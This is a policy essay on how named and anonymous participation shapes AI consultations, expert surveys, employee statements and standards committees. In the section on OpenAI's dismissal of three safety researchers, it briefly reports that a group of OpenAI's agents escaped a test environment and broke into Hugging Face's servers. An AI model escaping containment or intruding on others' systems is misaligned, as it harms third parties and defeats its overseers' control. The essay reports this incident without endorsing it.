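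The UK's consultation on copyright and AI, which closed in February 2025, drew more than 11,500 responses. The government had proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Among people who used the online form, 88 per cent wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3 per cent supported the proposal. Creative industries had campaigned hard against the proposal, so the percentages partly reflect how well its opponents had organised.

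In March 2026 the UK government said that it no longer had a preferred option. The US government had faced similarly lopsided responses on the same subject but left it out of its plan, so the number of responses doesn't explain the difference. British opponents also had allies in Parliament and the public support of famous musicians, and their names may have mattered more than the number of responses.

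### What a comparison can't settle

The table sets out the identity rules in six of these exercises.

| Exercise | Identity the organiser asked for | What outsiders can see | Check on identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Name of the person or organisation | Full responses, minus duplicates and sensitive details | None described |
| Canadian survey, 2025 | Type of respondent, with a name apparently optional | Answers without names | None described |
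| Canadian task force, 2025 | Appointment by the minister | Reports, names and jobs | Selection by the government |
| EU public consultations | Name and an online account | Answers, with individuals free to withhold their names | An email address |
| EU code of practice, 2024–2025 | Registration | Drafts without authors' names | Registration by the AI Office |
| India's draft data protection rules, 2025 | Submission to the ministry | No individual submissions | None described |

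Canada has about an eighth of the US population but received more responses than the United States published, so its participation rate was about nine times as high. Anonymity might have contributed, but Canadians could also answer a few questions online, whereas Americans had to write a document and send it by email or post. The US total also excludes duplicates. The subjects, political climate and publicity differed too, and no government has run the same consultation under both rules.

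Comparing people within one consultation would remove some of these differences. The EU's published answers could show whether individuals who withheld their names were more critical than those who gave them. But people choose whether to be named, and the most critical people may be the most likely to withhold their names. Any difference could therefore reflect that choice rather than an effect of privacy on what people write.

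A government could learn more about how identity rules affect responses by varying the default on its online form. A random half of visitors would see "publish my name" already selected, the other half would see "withhold my name", and everyone could change the setting. The government could then compare how many people in each half finished the form, disclosed an employer or criticised one. Every respondent would keep the same rights, and the only extra work would be making a second version of the page.

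## Anonymous surveys and signed statements on AI risk

People who work on AI have two main ways to tell the public how dangerous they think it could become. They can answer a survey, whose organiser combines the answers and leaves out the names, or they can sign a statement, usually drafted by someone else. Politicians and journalists quote both as the view of "experts", although the participants and the question they answer differ.

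### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues have surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences since 2016, inviting them by email. About 21 per cent of those invited replied in 2016, 17 per cent in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023, when 2,778 people took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results. Respondents as a group gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, whereas the 2022 group had put that date at 2060. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put that chance at 10 per cent or more.

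The other 85 per cent of the people invited did not reply. If 40 per cent of those who replied saw a risk of at least 10 per cent, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6 to 91 per cent. Both extremes are improbable, but worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed a smaller group and got a higher response rate. In spring 2023 it invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society organisations, and 51 (55 per cent) replied. Of these, 98 per cent agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should assess a model's risks before releasing it, test it for dangerous abilities and let outsiders audit it. GovAI published the answers without names but asked respondents whether it could list them as participants. Thirty-three agreed and 18 did not. Some of the 18 may not have cared either way,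 but others may have thought it unwise to be listed, even though readers could not have seen their answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts in the first three rounds spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote over 460,000 words to explain their answers. Unnamed respondents can therefore give reasons as well as numbers, and readers can judge many of those reasons without knowing who wrote them.

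The panel's eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, and their median date, on the same condition, was 2047.

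Experts gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that it arrives by 2050. These estimates imply a 40 per cent chance of arrival by 2050. A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would leave out the condition that it arrives this century. On the same condition, experts gave a 75 per cent chance of arrival by 2065, which implies a 60 per cent chance overall, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent between 2050 and 2065. These results are approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

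The institute also asked when most panel members would *agree* that AGI exists. An expert who privately expects AGI in 2035 should give a later date if she thinks her colleagues will be slow to accept that it has arrived. An earlier question on AI progress drew similar criticism because readers could mistake forecasts of the panel's future opinion for forecasts of the event. The institute revised its report, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

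Other questions can be checked within months. The institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. When the round opened, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median member of the public forecast 3 hours. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Short-term questions like this let an organiser report how accurate a group has been while keeping its members' names private. The superforecasters already have a track record because the tournaments scored their forecasts.

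The choice of panellists can strongly affect the results even when the panellists are anonymous. In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, while superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent, even after the two groups had spent months exchanging arguments.

Some panels are also very small. METR (2025) and the institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters on how AI might speed up AI research. The median of eight answers lies halfway between the fourth and fifth, so one expert changing their answer can shift it. A later Forecasting Research Institute (2026) study of AI's economic effects was larger, with 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

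Employers also survey their own staff, and may want to know who said what. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire about how employees use AI, asks for the respondent's name first, which makes it easy to follow up on an answer about coding habits. If a company also asked for names in a survey about whether its safety work was adequate, staff would have good reason to answer carefully.

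### Who signed and who checked

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center asked signers to confirm by work email and investigated any signatures that seemed fake. It published only the names of sufficiently prominent signers, because the organisers thought this would give the statement more authority and encourage others to speak. The list therefore shows that many eminent people agreed, but not how opinion divided among them or the wider public.

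In 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees signed a letter objecting to confidentiality agreements, often called the "right to warn" letter. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two who had left. Readers had to rely on the seven named signers, six of whom no longer worked for the company they were listed under, to vouch for the anonymous ones.

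According to AI for Less Suffering's summary, the signers asked AI companies not to ban criticism related to risk, to set up an internal reporting process with verifiable anonymity, to let employees raise concerns with regulators and the public, and not to retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Platformer complained that the signers gave few details of what had gone wrong. The confidentiality agreements partly explain this, but readers can check very little when a signer gives neither a name nor details.

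Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) calls the signers "verified" but does not explain how they were verified. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that one OpenAI employee, listed under his online name "Roon", wrote that he had signed with his real name and the organisers had changed it. The organisers therefore evidently held more information than they published. The unnamed signers are listed as "Anonymous" with their employer, but if the organisers verified them, their signatures were confidential rather than anonymous.

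The table compares the main surveys and statements.

| Survey or statement | Who could take part | Check on identity | What readers see | Share who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Authors at leading AI conferences and journals | Invitation by email | Combined answers | 15% of those invited |
| GovAI survey, 2023 | 92 chosen experts | Invitation | Combined answers and 33 participants' names | 55% of those invited |
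| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 round | Chosen experts, superforecasters and members of the public | Selection by the organiser | Combined answers and some reasons | No rate in the published summary |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Prominent people willing to sign | Work email, then staff checks | Names and positions | Unknown |
| "Right to warn" letter, 2024 | Current and former AI company employees | Named signers vouching for the rest | Seven names and six unnamed signers | Unknown |
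| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | AI company employees | "Verified", method unstated | Names or "Anonymous", with employers | Roughly 4% at three companies |

The last figure comes from Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signers on 28 July by the number of employees LinkedIn listed for each company. Zvi quotes his results: 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date and some of the Google signers work outside DeepMind.

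### One text, many opinions

Someone who posts a statement online, like a government running an open consultation, can't count the people who saw it and chose not to take part. If 10 per cent of a company's staff sign, that could mean that only 10 per cent agree, or that 80 per cent agree but only one in eight of them heard about it in time, found the wording acceptable and felt safe enough to sign.

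People asked to sign a statement must also accept or reject the whole text, whereas survey respondents can say how strongly they believe each part. A researcher who thinks AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and one who thinks the chance is 50 per cent could both reasonably sign the 2023 statement, and readers couldn't tell from the signatures that their estimates differed.

Each signature on *Pacing the Frontier* counts equally in the total, but the signatories' comments show considerable disagreement. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace of AI development was "yet dangerous" but wanted the option to slow it. Danny Sawyer of Google signed so that any attempt at pacing would be well planned, warning that a careless one might do more harm than good. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's attempt to build things smarter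 than humans, without knowing how to control them, "insane and suicidal".

The drafters wanted a text that all of them could sign. In it, they ask the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, but they do not ask it to slow anything down now. Zvi, who supports the statement, thinks its ambiguity about the dangers was deliberate and right, because fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of human extinction from AI, accused the statement of "softpedaling" the dangers. A survey organiser has less need to find wording that everyone accepts, because respondents who disagree can give a different answer.

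Signed statements can show people which of their colleagues agree, including the head of their own department, while anonymous surveys can show only that many of their peers are worried. In a February 2026 letter quoted by Axios, Google and OpenAI employees argued that the Pentagon's attempt to divide the companies could succeed only if "none of us know where the others stand". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing a statement in July, saying that it helped create common knowledge about the possible need for coordination.

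Signed statements also put pressure on people who haven't signed. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign after it dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. An online commenter compared the signatures with a safety paper's author list and noticed that only five of the nine people still at OpenAI had signed. When nearly everyone signs, a missing name becomes a kind of attributed answer, even though that person has said nothing. *Pacing the Frontier* put less of this pressure on staff, since most employees of every large company did not sign.

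### Whether named and unnamed experts differ

No study has randomly assigned experts to answer the same questions about AI risk either anonymously or under their own names. The closest comparison in the signed statements is the share of signers who withheld their names.

If people withhold their names mainly to avoid trouble with an employer, more of them should do so when a statement criticises that employer. The pattern so far fits. Six of the 13 signers of the 2024 letter, which criticised AI companies directly, were unnamed. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that roughly half of the 450 or more signers of the February 2026 letter, which asked Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's terms, were also unnamed. On *Pacing the Frontier*, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed as companies, 24 per cent of signers were unnamed.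 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped to shape that statement's wording.

Because the unnamed signers appear with their employers, anyone can also count them company by company. On 28 July the list stood as follows.

| Employer | Signers | Unnamed | Share unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
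| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |

Google's signers were about twice as likely as OpenAI's to withhold their names. The two companies that endorsed the statement had smaller shares of anonymous signers than Google. This fits the explanation that people are more willing to be named when their employer endorses a statement, but both companies endorsed it after the launch, when many people had already signed.

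Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival companies' talk of "doom" on the day the statement appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, yet only 18 per cent of Meta's signers withheld their names. Staff may have felt secure because Meta's chief scientist had signed. But Meta had only 62 signers, so nervous employees may have chosen not to sign even anonymously. The share of signers who withheld their names can't settle which explanation is right, because it leaves out everyone who didn't sign.

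People who withhold their names also seem to say less. Unnamed people made up almost a quarter of the list, but named signers wrote at least 63 of its 70 comments. The website may not have invited unnamed signers to comment, or they may have feared that colleagues would recognise their views or style. Readers learned that 267 more employees agreed, but very little about what those employees had seen at work.

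Forecasts allow a second, weaker comparison. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks people who have published, under their own names, more than one forecast of when AGI will arrive. Everyone on it who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved the date earlier. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier.

The views of the Forecasting Research Institute's unnamed panel shifted less uniformly. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panel members how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where level 7 matches the impact of credit cards, level 8 that of electricity and level 10 that of the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About 74 per cent of participants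 stayed within one point of their first answer, 15 per cent raised it by more than a point and 11 per cent lowered it by more than a point.

The difference between the two groups has possible explanations other than named forecasters herding and unnamed ones thinking for themselves. The panel's interval includes the second half of 2025, when most of the named forecasters who revised their dates were moving them later, so opposite movements may have cancelled out. The groups also answered different questions, one about a date and the other about the size of an effect. Finally, the named forecasters had chosen to publish, and people who have changed their minds dramatically have more to write about.

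Tracking named individuals has the clear advantage, as the same post points out, of showing whether people have changed their minds. An average can change just because different people answered. An organiser can track changes of mind without publishing names by following the same people under codes, as the institute did with its 264 repeat respondents.

In the GovAI survey, respondents from AI companies agreed with the proposed safety practices slightly more, on average, than those from universities and civil society. This suggests that employees don't defend their employers' freedom just because they can answer anonymously. The evidence is weak, though, because GovAI had picked people who took part in debates on safety, and many companies were already following some of the practices.

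The Forecasting Research Institute could test whether attribution changes its experts' answers by telling a random half of them that it would publish their next forecasts under their names. In 2026, 57.5 per cent of experts said AI's impact would be positive. If about 130 people in each half answered that question, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 12 points, which is too wide to detect a small effect. Taking each person's earlier answers into account would narrow the margin.

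### The dismissals at OpenAI

People who withhold their names are often afraid of losing their jobs. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The first version of the story named nobody, but the newspaper later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, citing unnamed sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

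OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but it did not say what information was involved. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that on 9 October the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

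The researchers give a different account. In July a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR, said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

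In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny being the source of a leak to the press. They argue that OpenAI had encouraged staff to consult outside safety organisations, and that if people can now lose their jobs for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone else has to guess what is allowed.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the researchers could have broken a written rule that managers had not been enforcing. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the policy and the messages to METR, and neither side has published both.

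The dismissals also do not show that signing a public statement is dangerous. All three researchers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name, and Wang had added a comment expressing worry about a race to automate AI research. But Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI signers in all, and the company had endorsed the statement. The dispute is about information passed privately to an outside evaluator. It may set a more worrying precedent for an employee thinking of answering a government's questions. An official can promise to keep the employee's name from the public, but that will not protect her from a claim that she broke company policy if her employer finds out what she sent.

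Korbak et al. also say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They have a stake in the claim, but they are among the few people frightened colleagues might tell. A future staff letter about as critical as July's could provide a rough test. If OpenAI staff have become more afraid, fewer should sign it, or more than 18 per cent of its OpenAI signers should withhold their names.

Earlier cases are also disputed. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Companies seldom say they dismissed someone for their opinions, so outsiders usually can't tell which account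 is true.

The clearest evidence of a penalty for speaking openly comes from former employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after press reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, a named signer of the 2024 letter, had refused the agreement when he left, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth.

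However, speaking out does not always end a career. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter by name, appear on *Pacing the Frontier* as Anthropic employees. A critic of one company may be welcome at its rival, at least while skilled researchers are scarce. This helps people with strong reputations more than it helps junior employees or foreign employees whose visas depend on their jobs.

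### Money behind the answers

Critics of signed statements often point to the signers' interests. The Next Web reports the suspicion that large AI companies use safety letters to obtain rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the chief executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, "It is their company. They could just stop." The statement addresses this objection, saying that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

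Readers can at least raise these objections to a signed list, because it shows where people work. *Pacing the Frontier* lists an employer even for its 267 unnamed signers. But when a survey reports that the median expert expects AGI in 2050, readers can't tell how many of the experts own shares in companies whose value depends on when AGI arrives.

Suppose a third of a panel hold shares in AI companies, and 70 per cent of them expect AI to do more good than harm, compared with 51 per cent of the rest. The published figure will be about 57 per cent, and it won't show the 19-point gap between the two groups. Shareholders could also give more pessimistic answers than the rest, if they thought alarming forecasts made AI companies look powerful and their shares more valuable. So a reader can't correct the total by guessing which way owning shares biases the answers.

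One reply is that groups with different interests give similar answers. The institute's superforecasters were chosen for their record of predicting world events, mostly outside AI, so they should have less professional stake in AI than the AI experts. Yet both groups gave the same probability of AGI this century and almost the same forecast of AI's impact by 2040. The superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts about AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years, with 69.8 per cent expecting a positive one. This is modest evidence that professional interest does not drive the experts' answers. It would be stronger if the institute separated company staff from academics, because opposite biases within the expert group could cancel out. It would also be stronger if the institute knew what shares the superforecasters own.

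Defenders of the 2023 extinction statement argued that most of its signers were academics, who would gain little from rules that protect large companies. Sceptics answered that professors have non-financial interests too, since attention to a distant catastrophe may spare them questions about harms their field is causing now. An academic post also does not rule out consulting fees or shares.

Publishing people's names is therefore a poor substitute for asking about their financial interests. Someone who has left an AI company may still hold much of her wealth in its shares, and a signed list that calls her a former employee will make her look independent. Survey organisers could ask respondents whether they or a close relative hold shares or options in an AI company, and publish the answers to the main questions separately for those who do and those who don't. Readers would learn more about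 the influence of money from this than from a list of employers, and respondents could remain unnamed as long as neither group was so small that its members could be identified.

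## Named and unnamed participants in AI standards bodies

Who writes a technical standard matters more for AI than for most products. A company that follows certain European standards is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, so the people who write those standards in effect decide the details of what the law requires.

### How a comment travels

Two AI committees do most of the formal work. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly run ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which had 44 published standards and 48 in development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up its European counterpart, JTC 21, in 2021.

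Suppose the safety researcher wants a draft to require testing by an outside laboratory.

1. She joins her country's standards body, usually for a fee, and takes a seat on its "mirror committee", which follows the work of SC 42 or JTC 21.
2. She proposes the change there. Some of the people she has to persuade may work for companies that would pay for the tests.
3. If the mirror committee agrees, the national body enters the comment on a standard form under the country's code, with the clause number, the reason and the new wording.
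4. A working group of experts from many countries goes through all the comments and accepts, amends or rejects each one. If her national body has appointed her to the group, she can argue for the change herself.
5. The national bodies vote on the revised draft.

Each successive audience learns less about who made a comment. The mirror committee knows who the commenter is and usually who employs her. The working group hears her name and country. Anyone reading the comment form sees only the country, and the published standard includes nothing about who commented.

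In Europe, people outside the committees get one formal chance to comment, during the public enquiry on a nearly finished draft. Anyone in a member country can then comment through the national body without joining it, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The newsletter warns that some countries stop taking comments before the European deadline. Drafts are confidential at other stages.

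EU law also guarantees a place to four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. They receive EU grants but have no vote. In a presentation at a CEN-CENELEC (2026) seminar, the trade unions described their right to give a formal opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". The unions could try to influence votes through the national bodies instead, but they do not have an expert for each of the 34 members.

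### Two more open procedures

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, has no national votes and no membership fee. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, post to it and read the archive. Drafts appear online with their authors' names and usually their employers. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group to design a way for website owners to state whether AI developers may use their content, and anyone can look up who argued for which wording.

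IETF participants must also disclose any patent they know that they or their employers hold on a proposal they make or discuss. They do not have to disclose who is paying them. Their input is attributed to the name they give, but nobody checks that the person behind an email address is who they claim to be.

Chairs of IETF working groups look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. According to IETF guidance, five people in favour and a hundred against can still be rough consensus if the group has properly answered the objections. A company therefore gains little by sending many people to repeat the same argument.

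In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a pilot project for "zero drafts", which aims to collect opinions before a committee starts work. NIST staff choose a topic, such as how to document datasets and models, and publish an outline. They take comments by email and write a fuller text, which they then offer to a private standards body. That body can rewrite it under its usual procedure.

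A researcher could comment on a NIST zero draft without paying a fee, holding a committee seat or getting her country's agreement. She could also comment before anyone had become attached to the wording. But NIST staff write the drafts, so unless they publish the emails they receive, outsiders can see what changed between versions but not who asked for the changes.

| Process | Who can comment | Name on the comment | What outsiders can see |
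|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Members of a national body | The country's | Late drafts and the published standard |
| JTC 21 | Members of a national body, and anyone in a member country during the public enquiry | The country's | The enquiry draft and the published standard |
| IETF | Anyone with an email address | The contributor's | All drafts and the mailing list |
| NIST zero drafts | Anyone with an email address | The contributor's, seen by NIST staff | NIST's outlines and drafts |

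### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, one of the campaign groups that criticised the drafting of the EU's code of practice, asked JTC 21's secretariat for a list of participants and got no answer, so it compiled its own for *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others whom posts or conference pages described as members. It also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards work.

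Of the 143 people identified, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, 13 from civil society and 29 from elsewhere. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees in the group.

The 55 per cent is a rough figure. The European Commission said the committee had more than 200 experts. If it had exactly 200, and all 143 were genuine members, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent. There is also an obvious reason to suspect bias in who mentions the committee online, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no such reason. A consultant can win clients by advertising a place on JTC 21, while a civil servant gains little from it.

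The few national bodies that publish their mirror committees' membership provide firmer evidence of the same pattern. In the United Kingdom, more than half of the 89 members came from industry and two came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 came from industry. Membership lists may understate companies' role, since an officer on one national committee said that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the text.

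Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, agreed on the record that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry supplied most participants but called this "a functional feature of standards", which need technical knowledge. It added that civil society was better represented than in other areas of safety regulation. The study includes no reply from the companies.

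A year later, the European Commission gave a different picture of the committee in response to questions from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

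The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had called themselves independents, the companies' share would fall to 38 per cent and everyone else's would rise to 62 per cent. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because the results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission also gave no response rate.

Knowing participants' employers would also help the other people in the meetings. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands to voice very similar opinions, when "they all have the same line manager". A chair who took them for seven independent experts, each right 70 per cent of the time, would move from even odds to about 377 to 1 that their shared opinion was right. If all seven were repeating one such expert's opinion, the odds should be only 2.33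 to 1.

### When the names were known

The fight over Microsoft's document format in 2007 and 2008 shows that named members can still swing a vote. Microsoft wanted ISO and the IEC to adopt Office Open XML (OOXML), the format of its Word and Excel files, as an international standard. A rival format backed by IBM and Sun was already one. Approval required two-thirds of the votes of the committee's full members and no more than a quarter of all national votes against.

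In late August 2007 the Swedish standards body met to decide its position. More than 20 companies, most of them Microsoft partners, had joined shortly beforehand, and a large majority voted in favour. It emerged that a Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part. Microsoft called the offer one employee's mistake. The Swedish body annulled the vote a few days later, solely because a participant had voted more than once. Sweden then abstained.

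Around ten countries also became full members of the international committee in the weeks before the ballot, and most of them voted yes. OOXML still failed in September, with 17 of 32 full members in favour (53 per cent) and 18 of 69 national votes against (26 per cent). Several countries changed their votes after a meeting on the comments, and OOXML passed in spring 2008 with 75 per cent of full members in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against. IBM had lobbied national bodies too, so the final result doesn't show how much difference the late joiners made.

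Everyone at the Swedish meeting could see who the new members were, so the story came out within days. But they had paid their fees and were entitled to vote. A minimum period between joining and voting would have limited their influence more than any list of names.

NIST included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers on which encryption depends, in a 2006 standard. The standard acknowledged help from staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, so outsiders knew who had taken part, though they did not know why.

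The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. In each round the generator holds a secret number *s*, outputs most of one coordinate of *sQ*, and uses *sP* to make the next secret number.

Suppose somebody knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. She sees one output, tries the 65,536 possibilities for the missing part and recovers *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, from which she can work out the next secret number and predict everything that follows. Whoever chose the two points could have chosen them so as to know *d*.

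The NSA had supplied the points, and the standard did not explain how the agency had chosen them. Two Microsoft researchers publicly described the possible back door in August 2007. NIST did not advise against using the method until September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. It later removed the method from the standard. The NSA has never disclosed whether it kept *d*.

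Emails released afterwards show that a NIST scientist privately asked in 2004 where *Q* came from. A colleague on the project replied that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating the point another way and that he was not allowed to discuss this in public. If they had used an open mailing list, other cryptographers would have seen the question and the refusal to answer it.

Knowing who proposed a change does not always reveal its purpose, though. In 2008 an NSA official put her name to a public IETF draft that proposed a small change to web encryption. Researchers found in 2014 that the change would have made the attack on Dual_EC_DRBG tens of thousands of times faster. The IETF never adopted the draft. Readers of the Dual_EC_DRBG standard or the draft needed a reason for the design that they could check themselves, such as a published method for generating *Q*, more than they needed the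 proposer's name.

### What closed meetings protect

Defenders of closed meetings usually argue that they make compromise easier. An engineer can concede a point in private that her company would not want to concede in public, and rivals can't agree on a text without concessions. The Federal Reserve's discussions became more scripted after 1993, which supports this argument.

But the public always knew who sat on that committee. The evidence is a reason to keep individual remarks private, but not to hide who takes part in JTC 21 or who employs them. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct seems to draw a similar line. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted it as committing participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full rule, which the Commission sent to the Ombudsman, applies when participants use meeting information that is not in the official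 minutes, which is close to the Chatham House Rule. Participants may read it more strictly, however, and one from a non-profit organisation said they could not even discuss who was on the committee.

Closed meetings protect an expert less from her employer than from the press. The company that pays for her travel knows what it sent her to argue, and one of her colleagues may be in the room as part of another country's delegation. Closed meetings most benefit people who disagree with a government or funder that has nobody in the room.

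The Commission's main objections to disclosure were commercial and legal. CEN and CENELEC earn money from selling standards, and the Commission argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm their interests. It also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standards drafting, because they would exclude AI developers and their expertise. That is a good reason not to ban developers from drafting, but it does not apply to the milder measure Corporate Europe Observatory had also requested, publishing experts' affiliations and consultants' clients. On publishing the membership of the drafting groups, the Commission said only that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would have to be assessed.

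The case for disclosure is strongest where a standard has legal effect. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level but does not define the word, so a committee that writes a test for it decides how much risk to other people the law allows. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the public interest required access to finished standards that form part of EU law. The Court did not decide whether this extends to minutes or lists of participants, as the European Ombudsman pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). The Commission maintains that the ruling does not cover drafts and minutes because they are not part of EU law.

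Defenders of the present system can reply that elected governments and EU officials still make the final decision. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and must approve each final standard before it has legal effect. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards.

This control has worked at least once. According to an expert on both committees, large technology companies pushed for Europe to rely on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because it mainly covers risks to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people. JTC 21 wrote its own standard in a working group led by the small-business representatives, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

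Officials can judge a text without knowing who wrote it, but they may miss what a well-organised group has kept out of it. The Commission's staff can't see which companies the experts work for, because the committee's platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

In November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the inquiry. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful. Her suggestions, which are not binding, encourage the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open about their procedures.

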